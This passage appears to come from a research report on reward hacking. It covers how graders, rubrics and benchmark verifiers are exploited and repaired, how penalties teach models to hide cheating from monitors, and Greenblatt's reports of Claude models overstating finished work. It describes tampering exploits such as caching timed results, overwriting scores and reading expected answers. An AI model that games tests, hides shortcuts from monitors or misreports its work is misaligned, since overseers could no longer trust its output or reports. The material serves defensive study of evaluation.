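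The measurements of the raters are still valid. People did approve more wrong answers from the trained models, and the programming result does not depend on the missing stories. But the study is weak evidence that ordinary training on human feedback has this effect, because the policy for the story questions had almost no way to earn reward by being right. Anyone running a similar trial should first check that the policy has enough information to do the task and that the grader has enough to recognise a correct answer. Otherwise, the results may reflect the missing information more than the grader's judgement.

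## Repairing the grader and attacking it again

An exploit proves that the grader is wrong about one output. A good repair corrects the grader's verdict on every output with the same fault without changing its other verdicts, so it has to address why the grader accepted the exploit.

When a judge has misapplied a criterion, the evaluator can switch to a stronger judge or simplify the criterion. In the experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, 36% of the undeserved credits came from judges accepting part of a compound requirement. The evaluator can split a criterion that asks for three warning signs into three criteria that each name one, so that an answer explaining two signs earns two-thirds of the credit. When the rubric has no criterion for the defect, a stronger judge won't help, and someone has to write the missing criterion. To counter tampering, the evaluator runs the output where it cannot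 reach the scoring files and tests it on inputs that the agent has never seen.

The evaluator then attacks the repaired grader, since a slightly different version of the exploit may still work.

### Attacking a rubric before training on it

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, automate this loop for rubrics that a language model writes. Their method, RubricArmor, repairs each rubric before any training starts. One of their examples is a question about the capital of France, for which the first rubric checks only that the answer names the right city. A round of RubricArmor then goes as follows:

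1. An attacker model reads the question and the rubric, along with a record of earlier attacks and repairs. It writes an answer that should earn full marks despite a serious defect, and it names the defect. In the example, the answer correctly gives Paris as the capital but places it in Asia.
2. The grading model marks the answer on every criterion. The attack fails unless the answer meets all of them.
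3. A separate judge checks that the answer really has the named defect, and that the defect makes it substantially worse.
4. A repair model revises the rubric, here by adding a check for the false statement. Each criterion must test a single requirement, include the facts needed to check it, and not overlap with the others.
5. The grading model marks the same answer with the revised rubric. The revision goes ahead only if the answer now fails at least one criterion.
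6. A reviewing model checks that the revised criteria detect the defect and that the valid old criteria are still there.

The next round attacks the revised rubric. The process ends after seven rounds, or after three rounds in a row without an accepted revision.

The condition in step 5 is weak because all criteria count equally. On one group of tasks, the repaired rubrics had 4.66 criteria on average. With five criteria, an answer that fails one still scores 0.8, so in training it would score higher than an honest answer that missed two minor points. A developer could fix this by making the new criterion a blocker, like those in the FrontierCode benchmark, so that any answer that fails it scores zero. RubricArmor also counts an attack only if it earns full marks, so it misses bad answers that earn four marks out of five.

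The researchers tested the rubrics on nine sets of questions, where each question had a better and a worse answer. A rubric was right if the better answer scored higher, and a tie counted as half right.

| How the model produced the rubric | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One prompt, no repair | 70.11% |
| Best competing method | 73.97% |
| Repair from described defects, with no written answer | 71.69% |
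| Repair from written answers, with no deliberate defect | 72.80% |
| Full RubricArmor | 77.09% |

The versions in the third and fourth rows each left out part of the method. Asking a model to criticise its own rubric gained 1.6 points, and writing answers without trying to cheat gained 2.7, whereas the full method gained 7.0. The fourth version also skipped the separate judge in step 3, so the comparison can't separate the effect of trying to cheat from the effect of confirming the defects. The rubrics grew only from 4.36 to 4.66 criteria during repair in the same group of tasks, so the gain came more from better criteria than from additional ones.

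The benefit also depended on the model that wrote the rubrics. On JudgeBench, which supplied four of the nine sets, repair raised accuracy by 11.5 points with Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite but by only 0.9 points with GLM-5.1. GLM-5.1's rubrics were already 85.4% accurate before repair.

The researchers then generated rubrics for 2,000 real user requests and trained three small models on them. They evaluated each model on five measures, and the RubricArmor rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 cases. In the other two, a competing method had slightly higher raw win rates, but RubricArmor led after adjustments for length and style. Some margins were very small. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge compares each answer with a baseline model's, RubricArmor's length-adjusted win rate was 24.3% against 22.8% for the next-best method with one model, and 42.4% against 42.2% with another.

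GPT-4.1 judged all these benchmarks. It was also the judge when Liu and colleagues' policy scored 89.6% on Arena-Hard by refusing harmless requests, so a high win rate doesn't rule out exploits. The length-adjusted results are better evidence, since padding is a common way to exploit a rubric. A more direct test would be to give the finished rubrics to a new attacker, preferably a different model, and count how often it succeeds. The original attacker may stop finding exploits because it has no new attacks to try, even though exploits remain.

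### Varying the rubric during training

Rubric Dropout, the method that Yang and colleagues proposed in August 2026, leaves the criteria as they are and changes which ones count. At each training step, the program drops a random fraction *f* of each rubric's criteria, keeping at least three. With *w* for a criterion's weight, *s* = 1 if the answer meets it and *m* = 1 if the program kept it, the reward is

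reward = Σ*mws* / Σ*mw*.

All answers to the same prompt face the same selection, so their rewards are comparable. The method needs no extra calls to the judge.

The idea is that an exploit often depends on one or two criteria, whereas a good answer does well on many. Suppose one answer leads its group by four points because of a single criterion, and another leads by four because it gained one point on each of four criteria. Dropping each criterion with probability ½ halves both leads on average. But the first lead becomes either four points or zero, with a standard deviation of two, while the second has a standard deviation of one. Because the reward for a narrow exploit is less reliable, the model should learn it more slowly. The researchers offer this as an intuition and do not claim to have established the mechanism.

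In the medical run without dropout described earlier, the gap between the training judge and the stronger judge grew from 29 to 44 percentage points. The table gives the stronger judge's scores for the 8-billion-parameter models, at their peak and averaged over steps 400 to 600.

| Criteria dropped | Medicine, peak | Medicine, late | Science, peak | Science, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
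| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout made the decline smaller but did not prevent it. Without dropout, the science score fell 21.5 points from its peak, compared with 16.4 points when half the criteria were dropped. The average late gap between the two judges shrank from 37.2 points to 29.5 in science, but only from 40.3 to 38.4 in medicine. At 60% dropout, the late medical score was half a point worse than with no dropout, probably because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that mattered.

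In medicine, the peaks were almost the same with and without dropout, so a developer who regularly checks the policy with a stronger judge could stop training at the peak and would gain little from dropout. Dropout is more useful when such checks are too expensive. The stronger judge in this study cost 20 times as much as the training judge. The researchers ran each condition once, so small differences may be due to chance.

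Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria ask for clear organisation in different words, dropping each one independently half the time removes all three only about one time in eight. The rest of the time, a neat template still earns credit. Dropping similar criteria as a block removes all three half the time, and block dropout scored higher than independent dropout in both subjects and at every model size. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the answers had the opposite effect, and its late medical score of 27.0 was the lowest of all the runs. This weighting may have favoured the criteria that the policy was learning to exploit.

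Dropout can only vary criteria that the rubric already has. A rubric with no criterion for dangerous doses will reward dangerous advice at every step, whichever criteria remain.

### Retraining a reward model on its exploits

A reward model has no criteria to edit, so a developer repairs it by training it further. In adversarial training, the developer pairs each exploit with a decent response to the same prompt and trains the reward model to prefer the decent one. Bukharin and colleagues designed their attacker to supply exploits for this purpose. With *r* for the reward model's score, the usual loss for a pair is

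loss = −log σ(*r*(decent) − *r*(exploit)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

Each training step raises the decent response's score relative to the exploit's, with a strength proportional to 1 − σ(*r*(decent) − *r*(exploit)). In the experiment by Zhang, Huo and colleagues, the gibberish scored on average about 16 points higher than GPT-5's answers, a gap that puts this factor almost at its maximum of 1. Once the decent response is three points ahead, the factor has fallen to about 0.05, and further training on the pair changes the model little. The developer then has to attack the retrained model to find new exploits.

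Testing a retrained grader on old exploits is a poor substitute for attacking it again. Exploits of one reward model often work badly on another, and retraining may fix one weakness but create a different one.

The best evidence that such retraining can help comes from Li and colleagues, who retrained a model judge, Qwen3-30B, on the strings from their search. The retrained judge also approved far fewer blank answers.

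Retraining only on exploits can teach a reward model to mark down anything unusual. The data should also include good responses that the model underrates, which the search by Pathmanathan and Huang found more easily than exploits. If the model rewards repeating the prompt, for example, the data should include some good answers that quote the prompt for a reason.

Other repairs combine several reward models or average their weights. Yang and colleagues note that these methods require developers to train extra reward models. If the developer takes the lowest of several scores, an exploit succeeds only if every model scores it high. This should work well against weaknesses that differ between models, but it doesn't protect against a weakness they share, such as a preference for confident invented detail that is found in all their training data.

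### Hardening the tests of a coding benchmark

In *Multi-step SWE*, Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) attacked the graders of their own benchmark, in which coding agents keep extending the same program. Each step has a verifier, a program that builds the agent's code, tests it and assigns the score. During development, the researchers submitted code designed to pass without completing the task.

The clearest exploit came from a task on BoringSSL, a cryptography library. The agent had to make an encryption function faster without changing its output. The verifier timed many calls to the function and compared the time with that of the original version. The researchers' exploit stored each result and returned it whenever the same input came up again. The verifier measured a 194-fold speedup for the exploit and a 38-fold speedup for the reference solution, which really was faster.

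A simple calculation shows why. Suppose that the original function takes time *T*, that looking up a stored result takes *T*/1000, and that the verifier makes 100 calls with the same input. Only the first call does the real work, so the measured speedup is

100*T* / (*T* + 99*T*/1000) ≈ 91.

The figure rises further with more calls, even though the function is no faster on a new input. The outputs are correct, so a stricter correctness check would not have exposed the exploit.

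The researchers repaired the grader by changing the inputs slightly on every timed call, so a stored result is useless and the function has to do the work each time. The verifiers for these tasks also generate their inputs at grading time and use different ones for the correctness and speed tests, so a program can't save its answers during the first test and reuse them in the second.

In this case, any reader would have been suspicious of a result five times better than the reference. But a program that stored only some of its results might have shown a 45-fold speedup without attracting attention, so looking for implausible scores can't replace changing the inputs.

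Most of the other successful attacks tampered with the scoring in some way:

| What the submission did | How the researchers repaired the verifier |
|---|---|
| Changed the recorded score | They sent the score through a channel that the submission cannot write to |
| Replaced the program that runs the tests | They made the verifier load its own copy first |
| Read the expected answers | They ran the submission without permission to open those files |
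| Contained a hidden copy of the original software | They scanned every file the agent could write, including compressed ones |
| Switched off warnings about outdated code | They recorded the warnings inside the running program |

Isolation solves the first three problems without anyone having to guess what future submissions will try. The scan for copied software is less secure because it depends on recognising the copy.

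The researchers made some checks stricter because trivial programs could pass them. In a task on laying out web pages, a single default value was right for most elements, so the verifier now gives credit for an element only if all its values are right. In a task on the Lua programming language, a program that never reports an error could run many of the tests to completion, so the researchers included tests that must end in an error. They also made sure that the code from the previous step fails the tests for new features, so an agent gets no credit for leaving its code unchanged.

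Zeng and colleagues tried every new check on the attack that had prompted it, to show that the repair works, and on the reference solutions, to show that it still accepts at least one good solution. To avoid rejecting other good solutions, the verifiers test a program almost entirely through its external interface, such as its commands and file formats, and ignore how the code works inside. The researchers acknowledge that some verifiers may still miss faults or reject valid work.

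### Repairs that reject good work

Suppose a new check catches 80% of exploits but also rejects 2% of good outputs. If 1,000 outputs pass the old grader and 10 are exploits, the check removes 8 exploits and about 20 good outputs. If 300 are exploits, it removes 240 of them and 14 good outputs. The same check can do more harm than good early in training and become worthwhile once the policy has learned the exploit. Estimating the rate of false rejections requires known-good outputs, which should be more varied than a single reference solution.

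Repairing faults that nobody has confirmed makes this problem worse. In the RubricArmor experiments, rubrics repaired from described defects alone were right on 69.1% of a set of difficult chat questions, compared with 74.7% for unrepaired rubrics. The researchers suspect that the new criteria penalised valid answers. When the attacker writes an actual answer, the separate judge can check it, so an imagined defect does not lead to a new criterion.

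Too many rules can also make a grader less accurate. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen team (2026) tried five versions of the instructions for a model that grades complete programs. For each of 104 tasks, the grader had to pick the best of up to four programs, with the project's original test suite as the reference. Versions two to four corrected faults the team had observed. For example, the grader had tested individual functions but overlooked programs that would not start, and it sometimes fixed a program's bugs before grading it. The share of correct choices rose from 57.9% to 67.4%. The fifth version added long lists of forbidden commands and further procedures, and the share fell to 59.6%.

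The fourth version picked the best program more often than the first, but the programs it chose scored slightly further below the best available on average (0.089, compared with 0.086). Its mistakes must therefore have been larger. A team that looked only at the share of correct choices would have missed this.

### Repairs that stop only the known attack

The quickest repair for an exploit is often a rule against that particular output. Developers might instruct a judge to reject blank answers, but the policy could then earn the same undeserved credit with a single colon. A test that only repeats the original attack would miss this and make the repair look successful.

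An evaluator can avoid this mistake by keeping some kinds of attack out of the repair data. If a search has found blank answers, stock phrases and copied layouts, the evaluator can repair the grader using the first two kinds and test it on the third. Testing on randomly held-out examples of all three kinds would be much less informative, because the repair data would still contain near-copies of them.

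The evaluator should also start a new search without the old list of successes. If the attacker makes 300 independent attempts and none succeeds, its success rate is probably below 1% (3/300, with 95% confidence). This figure applies only to that attacker. General-Verifier, for example, resisted the strings that Li and colleagues had found but still failed in training.

### Repairs that hide the symptom

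A penalty for cheating can teach a model to stop mentioning that it cheats. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. During training, terms associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in that reasoning. Anyone who judged the penalty by how openly the model discussed shortcuts would have concluded that it worked.

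The solutions showed the opposite trend. Features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If those features are a fair measure of the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model mentioned would have fallen from about 89 to 80, while the number it did not mention would have quadrupled from about 11 to 46.

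Google compared this with a similar run in which the model's reasoning was no longer visible to the grader. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which suggests that the penalty on the reasoning caused the decline.

The evidence comes from one small run and one comparison. The size of the effect may also depend on the model, since models with less control over what they write in their reasoning might hide less. Cheng (2026), who quotes the figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, notes that Gemini models tend to be better at this control than OpenAI's.

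Hiding the reasoning from the grader may not be enough. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, a research note on small artificial tasks, reports that penalising a model for mentioning something in its final answer can also remove it from the reasoning. When the researchers penalised answers that admitted to a certain kind of cheating, the model also stopped mentioning the cheating in its reasoning, even though it was relevant to solving the task.

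After a repair, an evaluator should therefore measure cheating without relying on the model's own statements. In the BoringSSL task, for example, the evaluator can change the inputs to see whether the function is really faster. If a monitor checks the model's reasoning for cheating, its reports are more trustworthy when they don't affect the reward.

### Updating the grader as the policy improves

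The Qwen team argue that no fixed reward can stay effective while the policy keeps improving. People cannot state everything they want from a program in advance, and often notice an omission only when they see an output that exploits it. Every grader is therefore an approximation, and training pushes the policy towards outputs where the approximation is wrong. A more capable policy finds more of these outputs, so the team conclude that developers must keep rebuilding the grader during training.

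They support the argument with Rice's theorem, which states that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property (apart from trivial properties that all programs have or all lack). This rules out a perfect general grader for code, but not one that is good enough for a particular task and policy. The practical question is therefore how soon a fixed grader stops being useful.

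In one experiment with agents that fix bugs, the researchers had already removed later versions of the code from the agents' copies and disabled internet access where possible. These measures seem to have worked against tampering. Agents tampered with the tests in 3.7% of attempts, and 47% of those attempts passed, compared with 60% overall. But agents retrieved material containing the solution in 4.3% of attempts, and 72% of those passed.

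The team added a monitor that checks the agent's actions, including its commands, its network requests and the files it opens. If the actions match a known shortcut, the agent loses reward. After each period of training, a reviewing model looks for new shortcuts in recent attempts and adds the recurring ones to the monitor's list. The table gives averages over three versions of SWE-bench.

| Share of attempts | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
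|---|---|---|
| Passed with no flagged shortcut | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed with a flagged shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed in total | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The same monitor supplied the penalty and produced these figures, so any shortcut it missed would count as an honest pass. The total in the last row fell by nearly eight points, which is some reassurance. If the policy had merely learned to hide its shortcuts, it would probably have kept most of the passes they brought. Actions are also harder to hide than a remark in the model's reasoning, because the agent has to open a page to copy from it.

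The experiment compares an updated monitor with no monitor. It shows that monitoring helped, but a fixed list of shortcuts might have done nearly as well.

The team's work on web pages shows how an update can give a judge better evidence. Their first judges graded pages from their source code and screenshots. Policies trained against these judges wrote longer and longer code, which raised the score. The new judge plans clicks, scrolls and form entries, a program carries them out in a real browser, and the judge grades recordings of the result along with the code. With this judge, code length stayed stable and the policy scored higher in tests. The team also had the new judge pick the best of four outputs and trained a model on its choices, which raised the model's score in a human evaluation from 78 to 84.

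*DUET* (Gao, Pal and colleagues, 2026) tests more directly whether a grader benefits from changing along with the model it grades. The method uses two agents, a solver that does the tasks and a grader that gives each result a score and a written critique. It improves them by rewriting their instructions, without changing the underlying models. After each batch of tasks, an updating agent examines the results and revises the grader's instructions in odd rounds and the solver's in even rounds. The updates use no reference answers. A separate set of labelled tasks is used only to choose the best version and decide when to stop.

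The researchers tested the graders on pairs of outputs in which each benchmark's own evaluator had identified the better one. The grader's agreement with the evaluators rose from 67.9% to 75.0% on financial questions and from 68.4% to 78.5% on office tasks involving spreadsheets. It rose by less than one percentage point on two other benchmarks, but these only record success or failure, so their pairs may not test finer judgements.

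When the researchers improved the grader but kept the solver fixed, agreement on the financial questions reached only 68.8%. This supports the idea that a changing solver exposes faults that a fixed one does not. The solver improved too, from 92.8 to 96.5 on the same benchmark. The better of two methods that kept the starting grader fixed reached 94.4.

However, DUET also did well with a good grader that never changed. When the researchers used the benchmark's own evaluator throughout, the solver scored 96.0 on the financial questions. On the other three benchmarks, the fixed evaluator gave a better result on one, a worse result on another and the same result on the third. The DUET runs changed only instructions and were much shorter than a full training run, so they don't refute the Qwen team's argument, but they suggest that updating matters most when the first grader is poor. The researchers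 also used no human judgements, so we can't tell from the study whether the graders came closer to what people want.

Updating a grader can also make it worse. DUET normally returns to tasks whose scores have recently changed. When the researchers had it go through the tasks in a fixed order instead, the solver still reached 95.9, but the grader's agreement with the labelled pairs ended at 62.7%, about five points below where it had started. This decline could not be seen in the solver's results. A developer who updates a grader during training therefore needs a set of trusted judgements that the updates never use. Saving outputs from earlier checkpoints and regrading them after each update also helps to show whether a change in scores comes from the policy or the grader.

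## Why graders reward immediate correctness and miss later costs

A repaired grader can still reward work that causes problems later, because it grades the work before those problems appear. For example, a test suite runs a new patch before anyone has tried to build on it, so the suite cannot measure how hard that would be.

The argument that such grading distorts training has three steps. First, a grader can score only what exists when it grades. Second, some problems arise only when someone changes, extends or relies on the output. Third, optimisation shifts effort from what the score leaves out to what it includes. The first two steps are hard to dispute, but they show only that the score is incomplete. The third step, which concerns how models respond to an incomplete score, does not always hold.

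### Two patches with equal scores

Suppose that two patches fix the same bug and pass the same tests. Over the next year, programmers make five further changes to that part of the code. The first patch adds six hours to each change, and the second adds one hour. The later costs are

5 × 6 = 30 hours and 5 × 1 = 5 hours,

but both patches score 1.

A reward based on the tests alone gives training no reason to prefer either patch. That changes if the first is quicker to write. An agent with a limited budget will finish it more often, and the developer may also charge the agent for its time. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) describes how the company trained a coding model with the reward

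*R* = *S* − λ*C*,

where *S* is 1 for a successful attempt and 0 for a failed one, *C* is the cost of the attempt, and λ sets the size of the penalty. If success means passing the tests, the cheaper of two passing patches always earns more.

Even a tiny penalty can matter. Suppose the quick patch uses 2 units, the careful one uses 3, and λ is 0.1, so the rewards are 0.8 and 0.7. In a group of eight attempts with four of each, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.05. Group Relative Policy Optimization then gives the quick patches an advantage of +1 and the careful ones −1. The advantages would be the same with λ at 0.01, because the formula divides by the standard deviation. Cognition uses a different baseline, so these figures illustrate the pressure toward quick patches but do not describe its model.

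Even if the quick patch saves two hours of writing, a single later change makes it more work overall than the careful patch. But if the code is a script that someone will run once and delete, the quick patch is the right choice. A grader would therefore have to know something about the code's future to score the patches correctly.

### Paying for the part that can be measured

Economists have studied this problem in the design of pay. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmström and Milgrom (1991) consider an employee who divides effort between several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure well. In one of their examples, a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores may spend less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking.

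Their model assumes that pay rises in a straight line with measured performance, that the measurements are noisy, and that the employee dislikes risk. A simpler version without noise is enough to show the mechanism. Let *t*₁ be effort on the measured task, which earns α per unit, and *t*₂ effort on the unmeasured task, which the employee personally values at 1 per unit. The effort costs the employee

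½*t*₁² + ½*t*₂² + *kt*₁*t*₂.

When *k* is positive, work on one task makes work on the other more tiring. When it is negative, each makes the other easier. The employee's best choice, as long as neither amount is negative, is

*t*₁ = (α − *k*) / (1 − *k*²) and *t*₂ = (1 − *k*α) / (1 − *k*²).

| | Bonus α | Measured effort | Unmeasured effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks compete (*k* = 0.5) | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
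| Tasks compete (*k* = 0.5) | 2 | 2.00 | 0 |
| Tasks help each other (*k* = −0.5) | 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Tasks help each other (*k* = −0.5) | 2 | 3.33 | 2.67 |

Doubling the bonus eliminates the unmeasured work in the first case and increases it by a third in the second. Holmström and Milgrom conclude that an employer should weaken the incentive for the measured task when the tasks compete, and strengthen it when they help each other. In the extreme case where the employer gets nothing of value without the unmeasured work, and the employee would do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus, the best contract is a fixed wage.

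The comparison with an employee is loose, since a language model does not get tired or draw a salary. But each attempt has a limited number of tokens, and tokens used to tidy a program are not available for getting it to pass. The model's rough equivalent of an employee caring about unmeasured work is the habits it learned earlier, for instance from reading well-organised code. If the reward never supports those habits, training can weaken them whenever a shorter route scores as well. The closest equivalent to a fixed wage is optimising the score less, for example by stopping training early.

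### Optimising a score that omits something

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) applies similar reasoning to a machine that pursues whatever objective it receives. In the paper's model, the state of the world has *L* attributes, and a person wants more of each. The machine's objective includes only *J* of them, where *J* < *L*. Resources are limited, so once the machine has made every improvement that requires no tradeoff, it can raise an attribute in its objective only by taking resources from one the objective omits.

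For example, let *c* be correctness and *m* be ease of change, with *c* + *m* = 10, and let the value to the person be log *c* + log *m*. An even split gives a value of about 3.2. A machine that maximises only *c* moves to *c* = 9, where the value is 2.2, and then to *c* = 9.9, where it is roughly zero. By then the score, *c*, has nearly doubled. The value keeps falling without limit as *c* approaches 10.

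Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this outcome is unavoidable if, for every level of value, the set of possible states at least that good is closed and bounded. Optimising any incomplete objective for long enough then drives the value as low as one likes. Roughly, the condition means that moving too far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad.

This result applies to code in a weaker form. If optimisation goes far enough and resources are limited, it improves the attributes the grader scores by making the one it leaves out worse. But a team can throw away a bad program and write a new one, so the loss is limited to the effort of a rewrite. Training also stops after a finite number of steps, perhaps before correctness and ease of change begin to compete for resources.

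The paper also considers two remedies: making the machine leave the missing attributes unchanged, or having the person revise the objective as the process goes on. A coding benchmark that limits how much of a program a patch may change is a crude form of the first, and the Qwen team's updated monitor resembles the second.

### When correctness and quality come from the same effort

Both arguments assume that the scored and unscored parts compete, but in programming they often don't. A programmer who works out why a bug occurs is more likely to write a correct fix and to put it in the right place. Rewarding correctness then improves both, as in the lower half of the table above.

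Cognition's results fit this more hopeful view. The company trained SWE-2 from Kimi K3, an open model, and used the cost penalty throughout. On version 1.1 of its FrontierCode benchmark, which grades quality as well as correctness, SWE-2 scored 50.0% and Kimi K3 scored 44.2%. At its medium effort setting, SWE-2 also beat the company's previous model at 81% lower cost. Cognition attributes the savings largely to the model reading code in a more focused way before it starts to edit. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the penalty, because the training data and the tests used for grading also changed. Still, a model can become cheaper by wasting less effort, without writing worse code.

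The grader's effect probably changes as a model improves. While many attempts fail, understanding the program better raises the score and may also improve the code. Once nearly every attempt passes, better understanding no longer raises the score, and the remaining differences in reward come from how much effort each attempt takes. A grader that was harmless for a weak model could then start to favour quick patches.

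### Faults that make code hard to change

Faults that make code hard to maintain can cause specific problems later. For example, suppose an online shop duplicates its discount calculation, with separate code for the checkout page and the invoice. Both copies are correct when the tests run. When the discount changes, a programmer updates the checkout but overlooks the invoice, and customers receive bills that do not match what they paid.

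Another fault is misplaced responsibility, where one part of a program does a job that belongs to another. If the function that sends a file also checks its contents, someone who later changes the validation rules will look in the receiving module, where the checks belong, and miss the ones in the sending function. The program works correctly until the two sets of rules conflict.

Suppressed errors also make problems take longer to diagnose. A function that looks up a customer's orders might return an empty list when it cannot reach the database, instead of reporting the failure. Every customer then appears to have placed no orders, and whoever investigates has to work backwards from the wrong result without an error message. The o4-mini patch that commented out a failing assertion had the same fault, since the tests passed but the program no longer gave the warning.

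### Needle in the Repo

*Needle in the Repo* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested directly for faults of this kind. The benchmark, released in March, consists of 21 small C++ programs, each with a request for a change. The researchers wrote each program so that a model could satisfy the request either by following the existing design or by taking a shortcut, and both approaches produce the right behaviour.

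One program has code that reads and checks search filters. The request is to accept filters in a new single-line form, such as "status=open, priority=3". A good solution converts the line into the program's existing format and passes it to the existing code. The shortcut is to write separate code for the new form, with its own rules for numbers and its own error messages. The request mentions neither option.

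Hidden tests then check the behaviour, and a hidden structural check looks for signs of the shortcut. In the filter task, the structural check searches for functions that convert text to numbers and for error messages repeated outside the module responsible for them. A solution must pass both the tests and the structural check. The researchers tried each check on good solutions, shortcuts and near misses until it separated them reliably. Eleven of the 21 tasks make several requests in a row, each applied to the code the model wrote for the previous one, so an early design mistake stays in the code.

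The researchers ran 23 configurations of models from four families, for a total of 483 outcomes:

| Outcome | Share |
|---|---|
| Right behaviour and sound structure | 36.2% |
| Right behaviour, but failed the structural check | 13.3% |
| Wrong behaviour, but passed the structural check | 31.5% |
| Failed both | 10.4% |
| Did not compile | 8.7% |

An ordinary test suite would have given full marks to the 64 outcomes in the second row and the 175 in the first, so about 27% of the solutions with full marks had a structural fault. The models did worst on tasks about keeping modules independent, where 2 of 46 attempts passed, and on tasks about dividing responsibilities, where 15% did. The best two configurations, based on GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.6, each solved 12 of the 21 tasks.

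Zhu and colleagues designed the tasks to make a shortcut tempting, so the 27% is not an estimate for everyday programming. They ran each configuration only once per task. The models could read the code but not compile or run it, which probably explains some of the failures. In practice, coding agents can run tests and correct their mistakes, which would make some of the wrong programs pass without necessarily improving their structure.

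Some of the checks are also debatable. In one task, a model must make an addition function work for four types of number. The check requires a single general definition and fails a program with a separate one-line definition for each type. The general version is easier to extend, but many maintainers would accept four short lines. The study counts structural faults and does not measure how much extra work each one later caused.

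Even so, the result refines the first step of the argument. The later problem did not exist at grading time, but in these 64 cases a possible cause did, and a program detected that cause immediately. The functional tests missed it because nobody had written them to check structure.

### Work that looks finished

The same pressure should exist in any work that is easier to make presentable than to check. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt describes using Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on research projects and other large tasks. In one case, models wrote questions meant to require several steps of reasoning, but the questions gave away an intermediate answer. When Greenblatt asked to see some of the data, the model presented a tidy sample without mentioning any problem, but it identified the flaw immediately when asked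 whether it saw any issues.

Opus 4.5 also left out substantial parts of a small project to reproduce a published experiment, and did not mention the omissions in its report. The missing parts were usually harder to do and harder to check automatically. Another model set up some new computers with a script that reported errors, but told Greenblatt that the job was done. The machines later did not work properly.

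In the most detailed case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to make a program asynchronous, so that tasks could pause and let others run, and to add a way to interrupt them. The model wrote asynchronous versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. It added no way to interrupt tasks and did no testing. The existing tests passed because they still ran the old code. In its summary, the model presented the old functions as deliberately kept for backward compatibility.

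Unlike the problems with the two patches, the flaws in these examples existed on the day of delivery, and a careful reader could have found them. The examples are mainly relevant to the third step of the argument, since the models' effort seems to have gone into whatever a quick look would reveal. Greenblatt guesses that training on hard-to-check tasks rewarded models for skipping the parts where a failure would be obvious, and for not mentioning it.

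This is one experienced user's observation. Nobody ran a controlled experiment that trained two copies of a model under different graders and compared their work. Greenblatt often pushes models close to their limits with little supervision, which probably makes such behaviour more common than in ordinary use. In many cases, Greenblatt could not tell a lack of ability from a tendency to oversell. The models are also several releases old. Greenblatt estimated about a 70% chance that the problem would be greatly reduced on comparable tasks within a year, but expected it to persist where experts often disagree about what good work is.

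### How far a better review can go

If the causes of many later problems are visible immediately, a closer review should prevent some of those problems. Experts catch problems that tests miss. In METR's study, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. FrontierCode, which divides its criteria into blockers and non-blockers, tries to turn that kind of judgement into a repeatable grade.

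The benchmark grades whether the patch works, breaks nothing else, passes the project's automatic style checks, and stays within scope. It also grades the quality of the agent's own tests and how well the code is written. Programs do most of the grading, and a model judges the code's quality.

In one new method, the grader checks the agent's tests by running them on the original, broken program, where they should fail. This exposes tests that would pass whatever the code did, which would give no protection when someone changes the program later. But the check is weak when the task is to add a new function. Any test that calls the function will fail on the old program because the function doesn't exist there, even if the test checks nothing useful.

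Another method allows for solutions that differ from the one the maintainer had in mind. A language model adjusts the tests to match an agent's names or wording, and the adjusted tests then run as usual. This reduces unfair rejections, provided that the model changes only superficial details and not the behaviour the tests require.

Lu and colleagues also attack their own criteria before using them. The maintainer who wrote a task tries to pass it with a deliberately wrong or incomplete solution, and Cognition's coding agent, Devin, looks for further ways to cheat. The maintainer then writes a valid solution that differs from the official one, to see whether the criteria wrongly reject it. Finally, the maintainer writes four solutions of different quality, which should receive scores spread between 0 and 100%. This last step tests whether the grader ranks acceptable solutions in the right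 order, which a pass-or-fail attack cannot test.

Cognition says this process makes FrontierCode much more accurate than SWE-Bench Pro. The size of the improvement is unclear because the announcement gives 81% once as the reduction in false positives and once as the reduction in all grading errors.

Two revisions followed within five months. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, version 1.1 distinguishes fair use of the internet from looking up the solution and gives zero to runs flagged for lookup. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, describes tasks from 55% more projects, with 43% more blockers and reference solutions that change 89% more lines. It also adds criteria for thoroughness. If the request mentions a bug in one place and the same bug exists in similar code nearby, the agent is expected to fix both.

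| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 49.1% for Fable 5.2 on the new version. These figures are average scores, not the share of patches a maintainer would merge. A patch that fails any blocker scores 0 and any other patch scores at most 1, so the share of patches that clear every blocker is at least as high as the average score.

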